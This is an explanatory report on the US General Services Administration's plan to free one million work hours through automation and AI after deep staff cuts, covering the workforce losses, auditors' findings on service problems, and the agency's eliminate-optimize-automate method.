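# The General Services Administration's plan to automate one million work hours after its staff cuts

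## What did GSA announce in April 2026?

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US agency that provides buildings, purchasing and technology services to other federal agencies. In April 2026 it disclosed a plan, which it calls the Million Hour Challenge, to free one million hours of staff time, partly by automating routine work with software and artificial intelligence (AI). The agency had lost nearly 40% of its workforce since October 2024.

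Michael Lynch, then GSA's deputy administrator, described the plan on April 14 at the OpenText Government Summit, an industry event in Washington. According to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), Lynch said that GSA had about 400,000 hours "currently identified", almost half of the goal. He called these hours "non-high-value added time", meaning repetitive manual steps that AI or simpler automation could take over. Employees could then spend the time serving GSA's customer agencies and improving procurement results.

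An analyst can identify an hour by finding a task that software could do, but the hour isn't saved until the software is running and the employee has stopped doing the task by hand. Lynch nevertheless counted the identified hours as progress toward the goal, according to Washington Technology.

Federal managers measure labor in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person paid for 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, or 2,080 hours. A million hours is about 481 FTEs, and the 400,000 hours from April is about 192. Paid hours include holidays and leave, so it would take somewhat more than 481 people to work a million hours in a year.

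The federal government's fiscal year (FY) starts on October 1 and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026. Lynch spoke a little past the middle of FY2026.

### What GSA does

GSA exists so that federal agencies don't each have to run their own property department and buying office. Two large services do most of this work. The Public Buildings Service (PBS) owns, leases and maintains federal buildings. GSA (2026) put its property at about 360 million rentable square feet in its January announcement of Lynch's appointment.

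The Federal Acquisition Service (FAS) buys goods and services for other agencies, including vehicle fleets, travel and charge cards. Will (2026), in *GSA appoints former banking exec as new government contracting head*, put its business in November at more than $125 billion, with about 16,000 companies selling to more than 80 agencies. In January GSA had said it oversees more than $116 billion in products and services through federal contracts. The two figures may not measure quite the same things, but they don't suggest that purchasing has shrunk along with the staff.

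Technology Transformation Services (TTS), which builds digital services for the government, is part of FAS. When GSA (2025) named Thomas Shedd to run TTS in January 2025, he also became a deputy FAS commissioner. Besides its two big services, GSA has staff offices that handle finance, human resources, legal work and other such work. GSA's *Leadership directory* from July 2025 lists eleven of these offices and eleven regions, which stretch from New England to the Pacific.

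The Million Hour Challenge covers the whole agency. It grew out of a pilot that GSA began in its finance office in 2019 to test a method it still uses, called "eliminate, optimize, automate" (EOA). GSA first drops unnecessary work, then simplifies what remains, and only then automates.

### What the freed time was for

Lynch said the aim was to "not replace people" and instead move them to "more high-value opportunities within the agency". He also said the plan would help with "some of the workforce challenges we've had".

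Taken literally, the promise not to replace people is easy to keep, because much of the staff had already gone by April and redirecting the time of those who stayed replaces nobody new. It is more doubtful that the method avoids reducing headcount in general. GSA's *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), a guide to the method published on June 3 for other agencies, lists "EOA FTE / contractor reduction targets" among its example goals, alongside customer service improvements and increased employee satisfaction. The playbook's showcase is GSA's own finance office, which came out of a two-year hiring freeze with 24% fewer staff, through attrition and the elimination of vacant posts. GSA could therefore keep its promise and still never refill the jobs of people who leave, and nothing in Lynch's reported remarks rules that out.

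Lynch also said the smaller agency had not slowed down. In 2025, GSA took on a central role in federal purchasing, led an overhaul of how the government buys, and launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. Its OneGov program, which negotiates software purchases for the whole government, made more than two dozen deals with technology companies. Lynch estimated that other agencies had saved more than $1 billion.

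The list is respectable, but it covers new and prominent programs, the kind of work an agency protects when it is short of people. We can learn little from it about how quickly GSA repairs a building or renews a lease, where a shortage would probably show first. GSA is also less optimistic in its own playbook than Lynch was in April. It writes there that agencies, having cut their workforces, "must now tackle the workload challenge associated with decreased resources".

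### GSA Labs

At the same summit, Lynch described a second program, GSA Labs, which puts early- and mid-career employees from different parts of the agency into small teams, each with an executive sponsor. GSA began by asking its senior leaders which problems in automation, technology and workflows they wanted to tackle but "just don't have the staff" for. That question is hard to reconcile with any claim that the agency has lost no speed.

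GSA then asked its workforce for volunteers to take on a second job without extra pay. More than 300 people applied. GSA chose 30 of them for the first group and gave them five problems to solve. Washington Technology doesn't list the problems, but it quotes Lynch describing the general aim as "trying to create interoperable systems and processes". Interoperable systems can pass data to one another, so people don't have to copy it between them.

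Lynch compared the group to an "internal McKinsey consulting group" and hoped that the work would also train future leaders. He gave no figure for the time involved, but the group would add little labor: if each of the 30 members spent one day a week on the program, together they would supply six FTEs. Those hours would come from the members' ordinary duties or their evenings, so a fair count of what GSA Labs saves would subtract them. The return depends on whether the teams build something that many other employees use.

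No public account of what the five teams produced had appeared by early December 2026. Lynch said in April that the program could grow, but that its second year and beyond were "a bit up in the air".

### One goal, several descriptions

Reports of the Million Hour Challenge disagree about how GSA will free the hours, whose hours they are, and how long the agency has.

In one account of the plan, GSA would use USAi to automate all one million hours, which include work by contractors as well as federal employees. This account appears in IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026), a news digest from a research center that IBM runs, and in Guava News' *GSA Aims to Automate 1 Million Work Hours After 40% Workforce Reduction* (2026), an automated summary. Both seem to draw on a single report about the speech from Federal News Network, a news service for federal employees,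 so they provide weaker support than two independent sources would.

The USAi detail doesn't fit easily with the rest of the evidence. In the remarks Washington Technology quoted, Lynch doesn't tie the million hours to a particular tool. USAi is also mainly a service for other agencies. GSA's own employees have GSAi, the chatbot from which USAi grew.

It is unclear whether the million hours include contractors' work. Government Executive's *GSA to publish ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies* (2026) describes them as workload for GSA's staff and does not mention contractors. The idea that contractors are included may come from USAi, which GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* presents as a tool for both agencies and contractors. Including contractors would give GSA more hours to automate. Cutting a contractor's hours might lower GSA's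 bill, but it would not free any time for GSA employees.

GSA's own wording is broader about the means. In the playbook the goal is to "shift one million hours from low to high-value work", and automation is one of three ways to do it. GSA also counts the hours it frees by removing policies, procedures and requirements, and by simplifying work within and across its units. An office that cancels a report nobody reads has contributed to the million without touching any software. (The playbook and the "EOA Handbook" that appears in some coverage are the same document. GSA used the second name in its press release.)

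The two versions still differed in June. At a conference that month, Lynch attributed about 400,000 hours to automation and another 500,000 to employees who had identified work that GSA could eliminate or optimize, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). By that breakdown, more than half of the hours did not come from automation. Yet FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours*, which covers the same remarks, credits AI with nearly the whole million. Readers who know the challenge only from headlines will overestimate AI's part in it.

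GSA's playbook sets the goal for FY2026 and FY2027 together, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported the same two years. Washington Technology's report of the April speech gives no period, so a reader could easily take the goal to be a million hours a year. The million could be a total over the two years, equal to about 240 FTEs in each year, or a yearly rate that GSA means to reach by the end of them, equal to about 481.

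### Who leads the effort

Until the autumn, Michael Lynch was clearly in charge of GSA's automation work. GSA made him deputy administrator and chief operating officer effective January 20, 2026, put him in charge of delivering its automation initiatives and asked him to champion its AI strategy. He had joined the agency a year earlier as a senior adviser, after running a British medical technology company and holding senior jobs at Eli Lilly and SpaceX. According to Nextgov's *Michael Lynch becomes GSA deputy administrator again* (2026), Stephen Ehikian, then the acting administrator, had already delegated the deputy's duties to him from March to July 2025.

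On September 30, 2026, *GSA is losing a key digital modernization leader* (Konkel, 2026) reported Lynch's departure. That was the last day of FY2026, exactly halfway through the two years GSA had given itself. No successor's name was public by early December, and it is unclear who is now responsible for the Million Hour Challenge.

Much of the rest of GSA's leadership has also changed. The head of FAS, Josh Gruenbaum, announced his departure in April, within days of Lynch's speech, and Laura Stanton filled in. On November 4, GSA gave the job to Jennifer Hill, a former banking executive who had advised the agency since February on consolidating procurement and streamlining its processes. It named Mark Weiss to run PBS the same day. Sam Corcos took over TTS in August, according to *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio* (Will, 2026). Corcos, who came from the Trump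 administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), is still the Treasury Department's top technology official, so he can give TTS only part of his time.

Ed Forst, the administrator who appointed Lynch, remains in office. Two of the three executives whom GSA credited in June as sponsors of the playbook also remain, at least officially: Nimisha Agarwal, the chief financial officer, and Larry Allen, who heads the office that makes government-wide policy on matters such as purchasing and travel. Below them, the playbook credits a handful of managers and analysts as experts in the method, including Chris Grigsby, the executive director of digital finance. Agarwal's office seems the most likely to run the challenge because GSA started the work there in 2019, but this is a guess based on the playbook's credits.

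## How did GSA lose nearly 40% of its staff, and what happened to its services?

GSA's staff fell by 36.8%, from 13,391 employees at the end of December 2024 to 8,467 in early January 2026. Most who left had accepted an offer to resign in return for months of paid leave, and GSA laid off comparatively few. Federal auditors later found that the agency had cut staff before trying to work out which skills it needed, and that some of its services had slowed down.

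### The headcount

These numbers come from *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency. GAO took the December 2024 count from the database of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, and got the later counts from GSA.

| Date | GSA employees | Change since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
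| End of December 2024 | 13,391 | |
| March 22, 2025 | 13,186 | −1.5% |
| June 28, 2025 | 12,819 | −4.3% |
| October 4, 2025 | 10,585 | −21.0% |
| January 10, 2026 | 8,467 | −36.8% |

The phrase "nearly 40%" comes from a spring 2026 Federal News Network article, which Lambert excerpted on a blog in *After DOGE-era Cuts, GSA Resumes Hiring, Scrutinizes In-office Attendance for Employees*. It covers the period since October 2024, about two months before GAO's series starts. To have lost 40% of its staff by January 2026, GSA would have needed about 14,100 employees in October 2024 and would have had to lose 700 of them before GAO's series began. That is unlikely, since PBS, the buildings service, shrank only slightly that autumn. The figure is probably around 37%, which makes "nearly 40%" a fair but generous rounding.

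Another figure in the same article conflicts with a loss of nearly 40%. In its FY2027 budget request, GSA plans for just under 9,000 full-time employees, which Federal News Network described as almost 1,000 fewer than the agency had at the time. That would put GSA at nearly 10,000 people in spring 2026, only about a quarter below its December 2024 level. To reach that number, GSA would have had to hire well over a thousand people in about three months, after hiring 232 in the whole previous year.

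A more likely explanation is that the budget counts full-time equivalents over a fiscal year, and FY2026 began with roughly 2,000 employees on the payroll who were about to leave. If so, the 9,000 isn't directly comparable with GAO's 8,467. Taken at face value, the target is higher than the January headcount, so GSA could grow slightly and still meet it.

GAO's series ends in January 2026. GSA has resumed hiring since then, so its losses may now be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. OPM's *Workforce Changes* covers the whole government through September 2026, when federal agencies had 258,108 fewer employees than on January 20, 2025. On December 1, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (Heckman, 2026) reported that OPM had disabled two dashboards as a precaution while it reviewed how much of the underlying data people could access.

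Few agencies shrank as much as GSA. The 22 large agencies that gave GAO their figures lost 11.3% of their combined workforce, and among them only the Department of Education lost a larger share than GSA. The Treasury Department, which includes the Internal Revenue Service, lost 26.1%. Two agencies that didn't answer GAO also lost a larger share than GSA, according to OPM's data. The Small Business Administration's loss was only slightly larger, while the US Agency for International Development almost ceased to exist.

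### How people left

The cuts began in January 2025 with a government-wide hiring freeze. About a week after the inauguration, the Trump administration sent federal employees an email known as "Fork in the Road". It offered them a deferred resignation, which let them stop working but keep their pay and benefits until the end of September. Some who were about to retire could stay on the payroll until December.

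GSA's staff had their own reasons to consider the offer. *GSA staff facing massive cuts and fears of 'nonstop' surveillance* (2025), an NPR story published by OPB, reports that in emergency meetings in early February, managers told some employees to expect deep job cuts and the closure of many offices. The managers also warned that those who stayed should expect monitoring, even of their keystrokes. The resignations that followed were legally voluntary, but employees who expected to be monitored and then lose their jobs anyway may not have felt they had much choice.

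On February 11, President Trump ordered agencies to prepare for large-scale "reductions in force", the federal term for layoffs. In March, GSA opened its own deferred resignation program to all employees and offered early retirement and separation incentives. It also began sending layoff notices and eliminated entire regional offices in its Public Buildings Service.

Two GSA employees told Nextgov/FCW that just over 2,100 employees had accepted deferred resignation by May (*More than 2,100 GSA employees have accepted deferred resignations*, 2025). Together with those affected by layoffs, they made up nearly a quarter of the previous autumn's workforce, which implies that the layoffs had affected roughly a thousand people.

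Very few of those people appear as layoffs in the final count. GAO has a detailed breakdown for the 4,360 employees who left GSA between June 29, 2025 and January 10, 2026:

- 3,675 had taken deferred resignation (84%)
- 223 resigned in the ordinary way
- 200 retired in the ordinary way
- 76 lost their jobs in a layoff (under 2%)
- 58 took early retirement because of the cuts
- the rest transferred, died, or left after a firing or the end of a temporary appointment, among other reasons

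GAO's yearly totals imply about 820 more departures in the first half of 2025. Even if all of those were layoffs, which is very unlikely, layoffs would account for less than a fifth of the 5,180 departures over the whole period.

Several things kept the number of layoffs down. In May 2025, a federal court paused layoffs at about 20 agencies until the Supreme Court set that order aside. In September, PBS withdrew the layoff notices of 392 people and invited them back. From November 12 until the end of January 2026, Congress generally barred agencies from using federal funds to carry out layoffs. Other people who had received notices presumably resigned or retired before the notices took effect, but GAO doesn't count them separately.

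More than 27% of GSA's December 2024 workforce left through the resignation offer, compared with less than 6% across the 22 agencies. The early warnings may explain much of the difference. An agency that relies on resignations can't easily choose who leaves, especially if it opens the offer to every position, as GSA did. The people with the best prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept.

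The payroll count does not reliably show when people stopped working, because GAO's later figures include everyone in pay status, including people on paid leave. That would explain why GSA seemed to have lost only 4% of its staff by the end of June 2025, when more than 2,100 people had already agreed to leave. Another 1,907 people who had taken the offer were still on the payroll on October 4 and left by January 10. If all of them had stopped working by October, GSA had about 8,700 people working at that point, although it officially employed 10,585. GSA had therefore probably been operating with roughly its January staffing for six months or more when Lynch presented the Million Hour Challenge in April.

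About 98% of the staff who left in the second half of 2025 held jobs the government classes as "professional" or "administrative", according to GAO's tables. The administrative group covers analysts and other specialists, not clerks. Technical and clerical staff made up little more than 1% of those who left, presumably in part because GSA employed few of them to begin with.

The plan aims to free time by automating repetitive manual steps, yet few of the people who left had jobs that consisted mainly of such steps. A contracting officer does plenty of paperwork that software might take over, but when the officer leaves, the agency also loses someone who can negotiate a lease.

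The number of newer GSA employees, those who were on probation or had not yet earned full career status, fell 65%, from 2,402 to 843. Some completed the required service and no longer counted in this group, and almost nobody replaced them because of the hiring freeze.

### The technologists

GSA also closed 18F under its layoff plan. 18F was a team of digital specialists within TTS that helped other agencies improve how they bought, built and shared technology. According to MeriTalk, GSA laid off the team in 2025 as part of cuts that the White House ordered and DOGE led, aimed at staff and functions they deemed unessential. GSA's inspector general listed an inspection of the closure among its priorities for FY2026.

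By October 2025, TTS as a whole had lost 67% of its staff, as the inspector general's office reported in *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). GSA IT, the office that runs the agency's own systems, had lost 40%.

GSA needs people to build and check the automation it plans to use to make up for its staff shortage, and it was already short of them. In August 2024, the inspector general told GSA to strengthen the security of its robotic process automation, software "bots" that follow fixed rules to do repetitive computer tasks. GSA later asked for another year to finish the fixes because it had lost "a significant number of personnel" and some key people were gone.

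### GAO's study of the Public Buildings Service

The most thorough account of the cuts is GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026), a study of PBS that Congress required in a 2024 law. GAO published it on April 14, 2026, the same day Lynch spoke at the OpenText summit.

The Public Buildings Service (PBS) went from almost 5,700 employees in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025, a fall of about 45%. It accounted for roughly half of the jobs GSA lost. The rest of the agency shrank by about 31%, based on the November figure for PBS and the January figure for GSA. PBS's property portfolio did not shrink as much as its staff. In December 2025, it still had about 8,500 owned and leased properties, with 359 million square feet. If the portfolio was about the same size a year earlier, the space per employee rose from about 64,000 square feet to about 116,000.

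GSA's former leaders had wanted deeper cuts, at one point seeking to eliminate more than 3,500 positions, or 63% of the Public Buildings Service, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026).

PBS reorganized at the same time. Until 2025, a commissioner in each of its 11 regions was responsible for that region's leases, repairs and construction projects. Under the new structure, employees report to national heads of leasing, project delivery and other lines of business. PBS started the change in March 2025 and meant to finish in July, but lawsuits and leadership changes delayed it until October.

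#### What GAO examined

GAO compared what PBS did between March and December 2025 with four practices that its earlier work had found useful in agency reforms:

- setting goals and measuring progress toward them
- involving employees and other interested parties
- monitoring the reform as it happens
- planning the workforce

GAO rated PBS "partially aligned" on all four. The label is lenient, because GAO gave it whenever an agency's answers to the underlying questions were mixed. PBS received it for workforce planning even though its officials said they had done none before the cuts.

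GAO also interviewed officials from five of PBS's largest tenant agencies: the Departments of Agriculture, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Justice, and the Social Security Administration. In July 2025, it brought together six former PBS commissioners to discuss how the service had worked before the reorganization.

#### What it found

PBS began to analyze its skills gaps only after most of the departures. In September 2025, while officials were still fitting the remaining employees into the new structure, they withdrew the 392 layoff notices, recalling those employees without knowing how many people PBS was missing. By December, they had started to analyze which positions they needed but were still unsure how many more people it would take to fill the gaps.

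PBS also had no way to tell whether the reorganization was working. Officials named goals such as more consistent service, less duplication and national standards, but by December 2025 they had no performance measures for any of them. They were drafting other measures, including how fully agencies use their space and how much maintenance PBS has put off, but GAO found it unclear how these measures related to the goals.

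Employees and tenant agencies heard about the reorganization late. PBS leaders first told tenant agencies in September 2025, and employees got an email and a town hall about it the same month. PBS later asked employees for feedback, but did not tell GAO what they said or how it would use their comments.

Officials told GAO in July 2025 that PBS had suspended its main survey of tenant satisfaction. They planned to restart it in December, without any questions about the reorganization. The suspension covered much of the year in which GSA lost the staff. This is perhaps the finding most relevant to Lynch's claim that the smaller agency had not slowed down, because the survey would have been the obvious evidence for it.

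#### What the tenants said

Most of the five tenant agencies said the cuts had affected them. One said its projects took longer because PBS had fewer cost estimators. When an agency wants to give back space it no longer needs, an estimator first has to calculate the cost of making the space fit for another tenant, and these estimates came late. In the meantime the agency presumably kept paying rent on the unwanted space, which worked against the campaign to save money on office space.

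Officials at another agency no longer knew whom to call at PBS, although before 2025 they had known their contacts in each region and met with them frequently. The Social Security Administration read a draft of GAO's study and complained that it did not adequately describe the agency's problems with GSA's recent lack of transparency. GAO then changed the text.

GAO's interviews don't show how common such problems were. The five agencies are among the largest of more than 100 tenants, and GAO warned that their views don't represent the rest. GAO asked mainly about the old structure, because PBS was still developing the new one, and it didn't measure how long any delay lasted.

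The tenants had complaints about the old PBS too. One said it had sometimes felt like dealing with 11 different GSAs. Most said PBS didn't routinely explain its delays, and two had struggled to get timely answers about repairs. The former commissioners valued the regional offices' local knowledge but thought it had often been unclear whether a region or headquarters made the final decision. So there was a reasonable case for reorganizing PBS. GAO didn't object to that, but it criticized PBS for cutting nearly half the staff before deciding what the new organization needed.

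#### The recommendations and GSA's reply

GAO recommended that PBS set performance measures for its goals, regularly ask employees and tenants for feedback and act on it, track the reorganization against milestones, and do proper workforce planning, including an analysis of skills gaps.

GSA agreed with all four recommendations. In a letter to GAO, Administrator Ed Forst reported some progress, such as new performance goals for the agency and short employee surveys, according to Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). PBS officials had also told GAO that they held a forum for tenants in December 2025, posted a new list of contacts and appointed "zone managers" who know the local property markets. In June 2026, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. GAO closes a recommendation only after confirming what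 an agency did, so GSA may have taken steps that GAO had not yet confirmed.

### Leases, contracts and accounts

The inspector general's October 2025 assessment covers the whole agency and has more specific evidence of problems than GAO's study. Like that study, it concludes that GSA made widespread cuts before it had effective plans for reorganizing.

Leasing is the clearest example. In one region, PBS cut its leasing staff by 56% while the workload rose by 37%, so each remaining employee had about three times as much to do. Contracting officers there couldn't negotiate full new leases, so they extended old ones or let tenants stay on after a lease had expired. The GSA Office of Inspector General had warned in 2020 that both are costly, because the government loses the better terms that competition among landlords can bring. This was one region, and perhaps an extreme case, but it suggests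 how a staff cut can lead the government to pay more rent than it had to, without anyone noticing for years.

Construction had similar problems. PBS cut its design and construction staff while it had more than 16,100 construction, repair and alteration projects under way. On one large project, the entire PBS team left. The builder didn't know whom to contact and called the inspector general's auditors. The new contracting officer came from another region and had no access to the contract file.

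Contractors waited up to five months for FAS, GSA's purchasing service, to process changes to their contracts. FAS had fewer staff, with far less combined experience, and more work because it was taking over purchasing from other agencies.

About 30% of the staff in the chief financial officer's office took deferred resignation. The office had no time to hand over many of their duties, which delayed work for the annual audit of GSA's accounts and caused breakdowns in financial controls. GSA presents this office as its model of automation, but six years of automating work didn't prevent these problems when so many staff left suddenly. The problems might have been worse without automation, but the inspector general's account doesn't show whether they would have been.

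Staff cuts also slowed the sale of federal buildings, one of the administration's main goals for GSA. The office that disposes of surplus federal property shrank from 75 employees to 48, according to Facilities Dive, a trade news site that summarized a separate GAO report. Disposals took longer to prepare because fewer people had to travel farther to do the work on site. GSA officials told GAO that the departures had left it uncertain whether staff had properly vetted and approved some properties before starting to dispose of them. GAO has also called GSA's plans for faster disposals unclear.

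More recent evidence comes mostly from people with a stake in the matter. In August 2026, several PBS employees told Government Executive that they were overworked. One said that PBS had lost nearly half its workforce "but retained 100% of the work", and that workloads had doubled for almost everyone. The employees were few and anonymous, but their estimate is close to what the square footage per employee would suggest.

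The federal courts want to manage their own courthouses and say GSA's service has worsened since the cuts. But they have wanted this control for decades. Forst called a Senate bill that would give them that control in 10 judicial districts "misguided" and cited GAO reports as evidence that the courts aren't ready to run buildings.

Some problems with federal buildings predate 2025. Forst told senators in May that half of GSA's buildings were in fair or poor condition, and the agency has a maintenance backlog of about $50 billion, which would take many years to build up. For the past 15 years, Congress has diverted about $1 billion a year from the fund that holds the rent GSA collects, money that could have gone to repairs. More staff wouldn't have fixed the buildings without more money, but GSA still needs staff to plan and supervise the repairs it can afford.

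### GSA's case that it kept up

GSA's own account is quite different. In *Administrator Ed Forst Marks First Year Under President Trump's Leadership*, the agency lists 23 OneGov agreements, more than $500 million in cancelled contracts within GSA, and a reduction of over 1,000 vehicles in the federal fleet. It also says it shortened the regulation on managing federal property by about 72% and the one on official travel by about half.

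Removing rules could reduce employees' work, since they would no longer have to apply those rules or document that they did. But the number of pages cut is a crude measure of work saved, because an agency can delete a lot of text that nobody was following. Cancelling a contract saves money but may leave employees with tasks that the contractor used to do.

The OneGov savings need checking too. GSA's inspector general planned to evaluate whether the program measures them accurately, MeriTalk reported.

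GSA has fallen well short of its original goals for reducing property. DOGE's website lists 264 terminated leases, about 30% of the 900 that GSA had targeted. GSA reversed most of its other terminations after officials discovered that closing the offices would affect benefits and services to the public. The administration has also announced plans to sell the headquarters of the Agriculture Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. These would be large disposals, but the disposal office, which is now smaller, still has a long list of other buildings to deal with.

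Like the programs Lynch listed in April, these results show little about everyday service. Lynch's claim is most plausible for purchasing, where GSA handled a growing volume of business and negotiated new deals, although contractors were waiting months for routine changes in 2025. Nearly all the independent evidence on buildings conflicts with the claim, but most of it also dates from 2025, and PBS may have recovered somewhat since it recalled staff and adjusted to its new structure.

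GSA's leaders have since acted as if the agency were short-staffed. In summer 2026, Forst told office heads that GSA needed to "meaningfully increase our hiring in certain disciplines". In November, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* (Robles, 2026) reported that FAS was also looking for recruits.

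## How does the eliminate, optimize, automate method work, and what had it achieved before?

Under "eliminate, optimize, automate" (EOA), GSA looks for work to drop or simplify before it automates anything. Its finance office started using the method in 2018 and improved while its staff shrank. But much of the improvement GSA now credits to EOA began as much as three years earlier.

### Origins in the finance office

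GSA's playbook dates the first EOA pilot to 2019, but the finance office had already launched the initiative by August 2018, according to *Organizational Transformation* (2018), a GSA case study published that month. The initiative began as a push for automation. The office's leaders gave their staff 100 days to build and deploy GSA's first bots, which, unlike today's chatbots, can't interpret a request. When the leaders reviewed the first processes considered for automation, they realized that the office could simplify or eliminate some of them. They then expanded the project from bots to all of GSA's financial work, including work done by the office's customers elsewhere in the agency.

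By September 2018, GSA had found 41 areas where bots might help, and in 29 of them bots would save between one and 100 hours a month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *What federal job automation looks like* (2018). GSA judged only eight areas worth pursuing at that point.

The goal grew quickly. In August 2018 it was 40,000 hours. The 2019 edition of GSA's *Organizational Transformation* largely repeats the earlier one but gives an "initial goal" of 200,000 hours. On March 28, 2019, the government edited a web page, *GSA's CFO Office Targets 200,000 Hours of Workload*, to raise the number of hours GSA had identified from 50,000 to more than 200,000. These are annualized hours, meaning the time a task takes over a full year. The wider scope probably explains much of the increase, since GSA now counted time saved outside the finance office too. GSA had already identified more than 200,000 hours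 when it published the higher goal, so the goal was less ambitious than it looks.

The finance office sent all its employees a "Workload Great Ideas Survey" to find work worth cutting. Almost 20% responded, with nearly 200 ideas. Executives reviewed them all and had planned the first projects within eight weeks of the launch. By its own count, the office soon saved 70,000 hours by dropping unnecessary reports, requirements and meetings.

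Gerard Badorrek, then GSA's chief financial officer, described the next batch in an April speech, apparently in 2019. GSA had identified roughly 230,000 hours, about 170,000 for bots and 60,000 for eliminating or optimizing work, according to Smith, who covered the speech for MeriTalk. So bots accounted for nearly three-quarters of the hours, even though elimination comes first in the method. Much as Lynch would seven years later, Badorrek also assured employees that the bots did not threaten their jobs. He argued that people hired for skilled work may spend 30 to 40% of their time on lower-level tasks, and that bots would free them for the skilled work.

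### The government-wide goal

The first Trump administration had the same goal for the whole government. Its President's Management Agenda, a 2018 plan for improving how agencies operate, called for "shifting from low-value to high-value work", and the finance office became one of the plan's showcases.

The goal's leaders surveyed federal employees to find out how much of their work was low-value, and more than 243,000 people at 24 agencies responded. On average, they considered 13.2% of their working time low-value, as Rigas, Murphy and colleagues reported in a 2020 post on the government's performance website. Extrapolated to the whole government, that came to about 500 million hours a year.

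The survey gives a rough idea of how ambitious the Million Hour Challenge is. If the survey's share applied at GSA in January 2026, its 8,467 employees were spending about 2.3 million hours a year on low-value work. GSA would have to remove about a fifth of that work if the million hours are a two-year total, or more than two-fifths if they are a yearly rate. But the estimate depends on what employees consider low-value, and employees who fill in a form often can't see who uses it.

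In July 2020, the goal's leaders set a target in *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work* (2020) for agencies to cut low-value work by 15% over two years. They estimated that this would save up to 25 million hours, although 15% of 500 million would be 75 million. GSA now led the goal with the White House budget office and planned to spread EOA to other agencies. GSA had extended the method to 1,700 of its own employees by the end of 2019, which produced a list of 500,000 hours, and hoped to reach about 7,000 by the middle of 2020.

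### Finding and ranking the work

GSA turned this experience into a three-phase procedure in the playbook it published in June 2026. The first phase gives an office four weeks to look for work to change and decide which ideas to pursue.

The office starts by recruiting supporters. It needs executives who can remove obstacles, and employees who know the work firsthand. Together they set goals and then look for candidates in one or more of these ways:

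- They can follow a process from start to finish and watch people do it. This gives the most reliable picture but covers few processes.
- They can survey the staff, as the finance office did. A survey covers the most ground, but the answers may be wrong, and people who take the trouble to suggest something expect a response.
- They can start from known problems, such as audit findings and customer complaints. These need little checking, but an office may end up fixing last year's troubles.

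GSA advises agencies not to include contractors in the survey, because that would trigger the Paperwork Reduction Act, which restricts how the government collects information from the public. Reports of the challenge disagree about whether the million hours are mostly employees' time, and this advice is weak evidence that they are.

Experts from different parts of the agency then review the ideas in two rounds. They first decide whether the problem is real and whether the proposed change would plausibly fix it. If so, they ask whether the agency has the people and technology to carry it out, whether a law requires the task, and which other projects would have to wait.

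The experts also score each project for impact and feasibility on a scale of 1, 3, 7 and 9. There is no 5, so nobody can settle on the middle. The two scores put a project into one of four groups, in this order of priority:

1. "Low-hanging fruit" has high impact and is easy to do.
2. "Quick wins" are easy but have less impact.
3. "Major projects" have high impact but are difficult, so they wait until the program has momentum and resources.
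4. "Thankless tasks" are difficult and achieve little, and GSA advises agencies to avoid them.

GSA gives six sample projects to show how the scores work:

| Project | Remedy | Impact | Feasibility | Projected hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace manual searches for project data with a fixed report | Eliminate | 7 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Drop duplicate travel-approval applications | Eliminate | 3 | 9 | 4,800 |
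| Give each project one identification number throughout | Optimize | 9 | 9 | None |
| Keep data for dashboards and reports in one place | Optimize | 7 | 7 | 1,200 |
| Collect all comments on a project in one system | Automate | 9 | 9 | None |
| Gather performance data automatically | Automate | 9 | 1 | 5,400 |

The scores don't closely match the hours saved. The single identification number gets top marks but saves no measured time, while dropping the travel applications would save 4,800 hours and gets a 3 for impact. This makes sense as management, because a number that stays with a project from design to final invoice may prevent a great deal of confusion that nobody has measured. But it's an awkward fit for a campaign that measures progress in hours, since the new number would add nothing to the million.

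The ranking also puts small, easy projects ahead of large, difficult ones. GSA reasons that early successes win over executives and employees, but an agency short of staff may never get to the large ones.

### Mapping the process and choosing a remedy

The second phase takes eight weeks. A team draws a map of each process in enough detail to see where the time goes.

In GSA's example, employees who want time off check their balance in a payroll system (four minutes, 250 times a month), file the request in a separate personnel system (eight minutes, 200 times), and email their supervisor (two minutes, 375 times). Altogether this takes about 56 hours a month. There are nearly two emails for every request, which raises the obvious question of why the personnel system doesn't notify the supervisor itself.

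GSA asks teams to record both processing time, when somebody is working on a request, and cycle time, which also includes waiting. The difference matters a lot for an agency that serves others. Contractors waited up to five months for GSA to change their contracts in 2025, presumably in a queue for most of that time. Automation that saves each employee ten minutes per change would count toward the million hours, but the contractors would notice only if the queue got shorter.

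Using the map, the team asks whether the agency can eliminate each step. If it can't, they consider simplifying the step, doing it the same way everywhere, or automating it. Most processes need a combination of these changes.

Elimination comes first because automating a task preserves it. Suppose nobody reads a monthly report. A bot could compile it and free the employee who used to, but GSA would have to build the bot, get security approval for it and repair it whenever an underlying system changed. Cancelling the report frees the same employee and leaves nothing to maintain. Rigas and colleagues quoted Bill Gates to the same effect: "automation applied to an inefficient operation will magnify the inefficiency."

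Simplifying a process first also makes the bot easier to build. Before its reorganization, the finance office had 11 regional versions of its main processes, and a bot that handled all of them would have needed 11 sets of rules. In 2018, an official describing GSA's first bots said the "biggest challenge" was optimizing the process beforehand, because nobody had properly examined how efficient the manual work was "in a long time".

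Elimination has its own risks. The finance office, for example, dropped a second review of certain financial work on the grounds that it was redundant and never found discrepancies. A review that finds nothing may be useless, or it may prevent errors because people are more careful when they know a colleague will check their work. An office can find out only by dropping the review and watching the error rate. The finance office's audits stayed clean, so dropping the review was probably the right choice.

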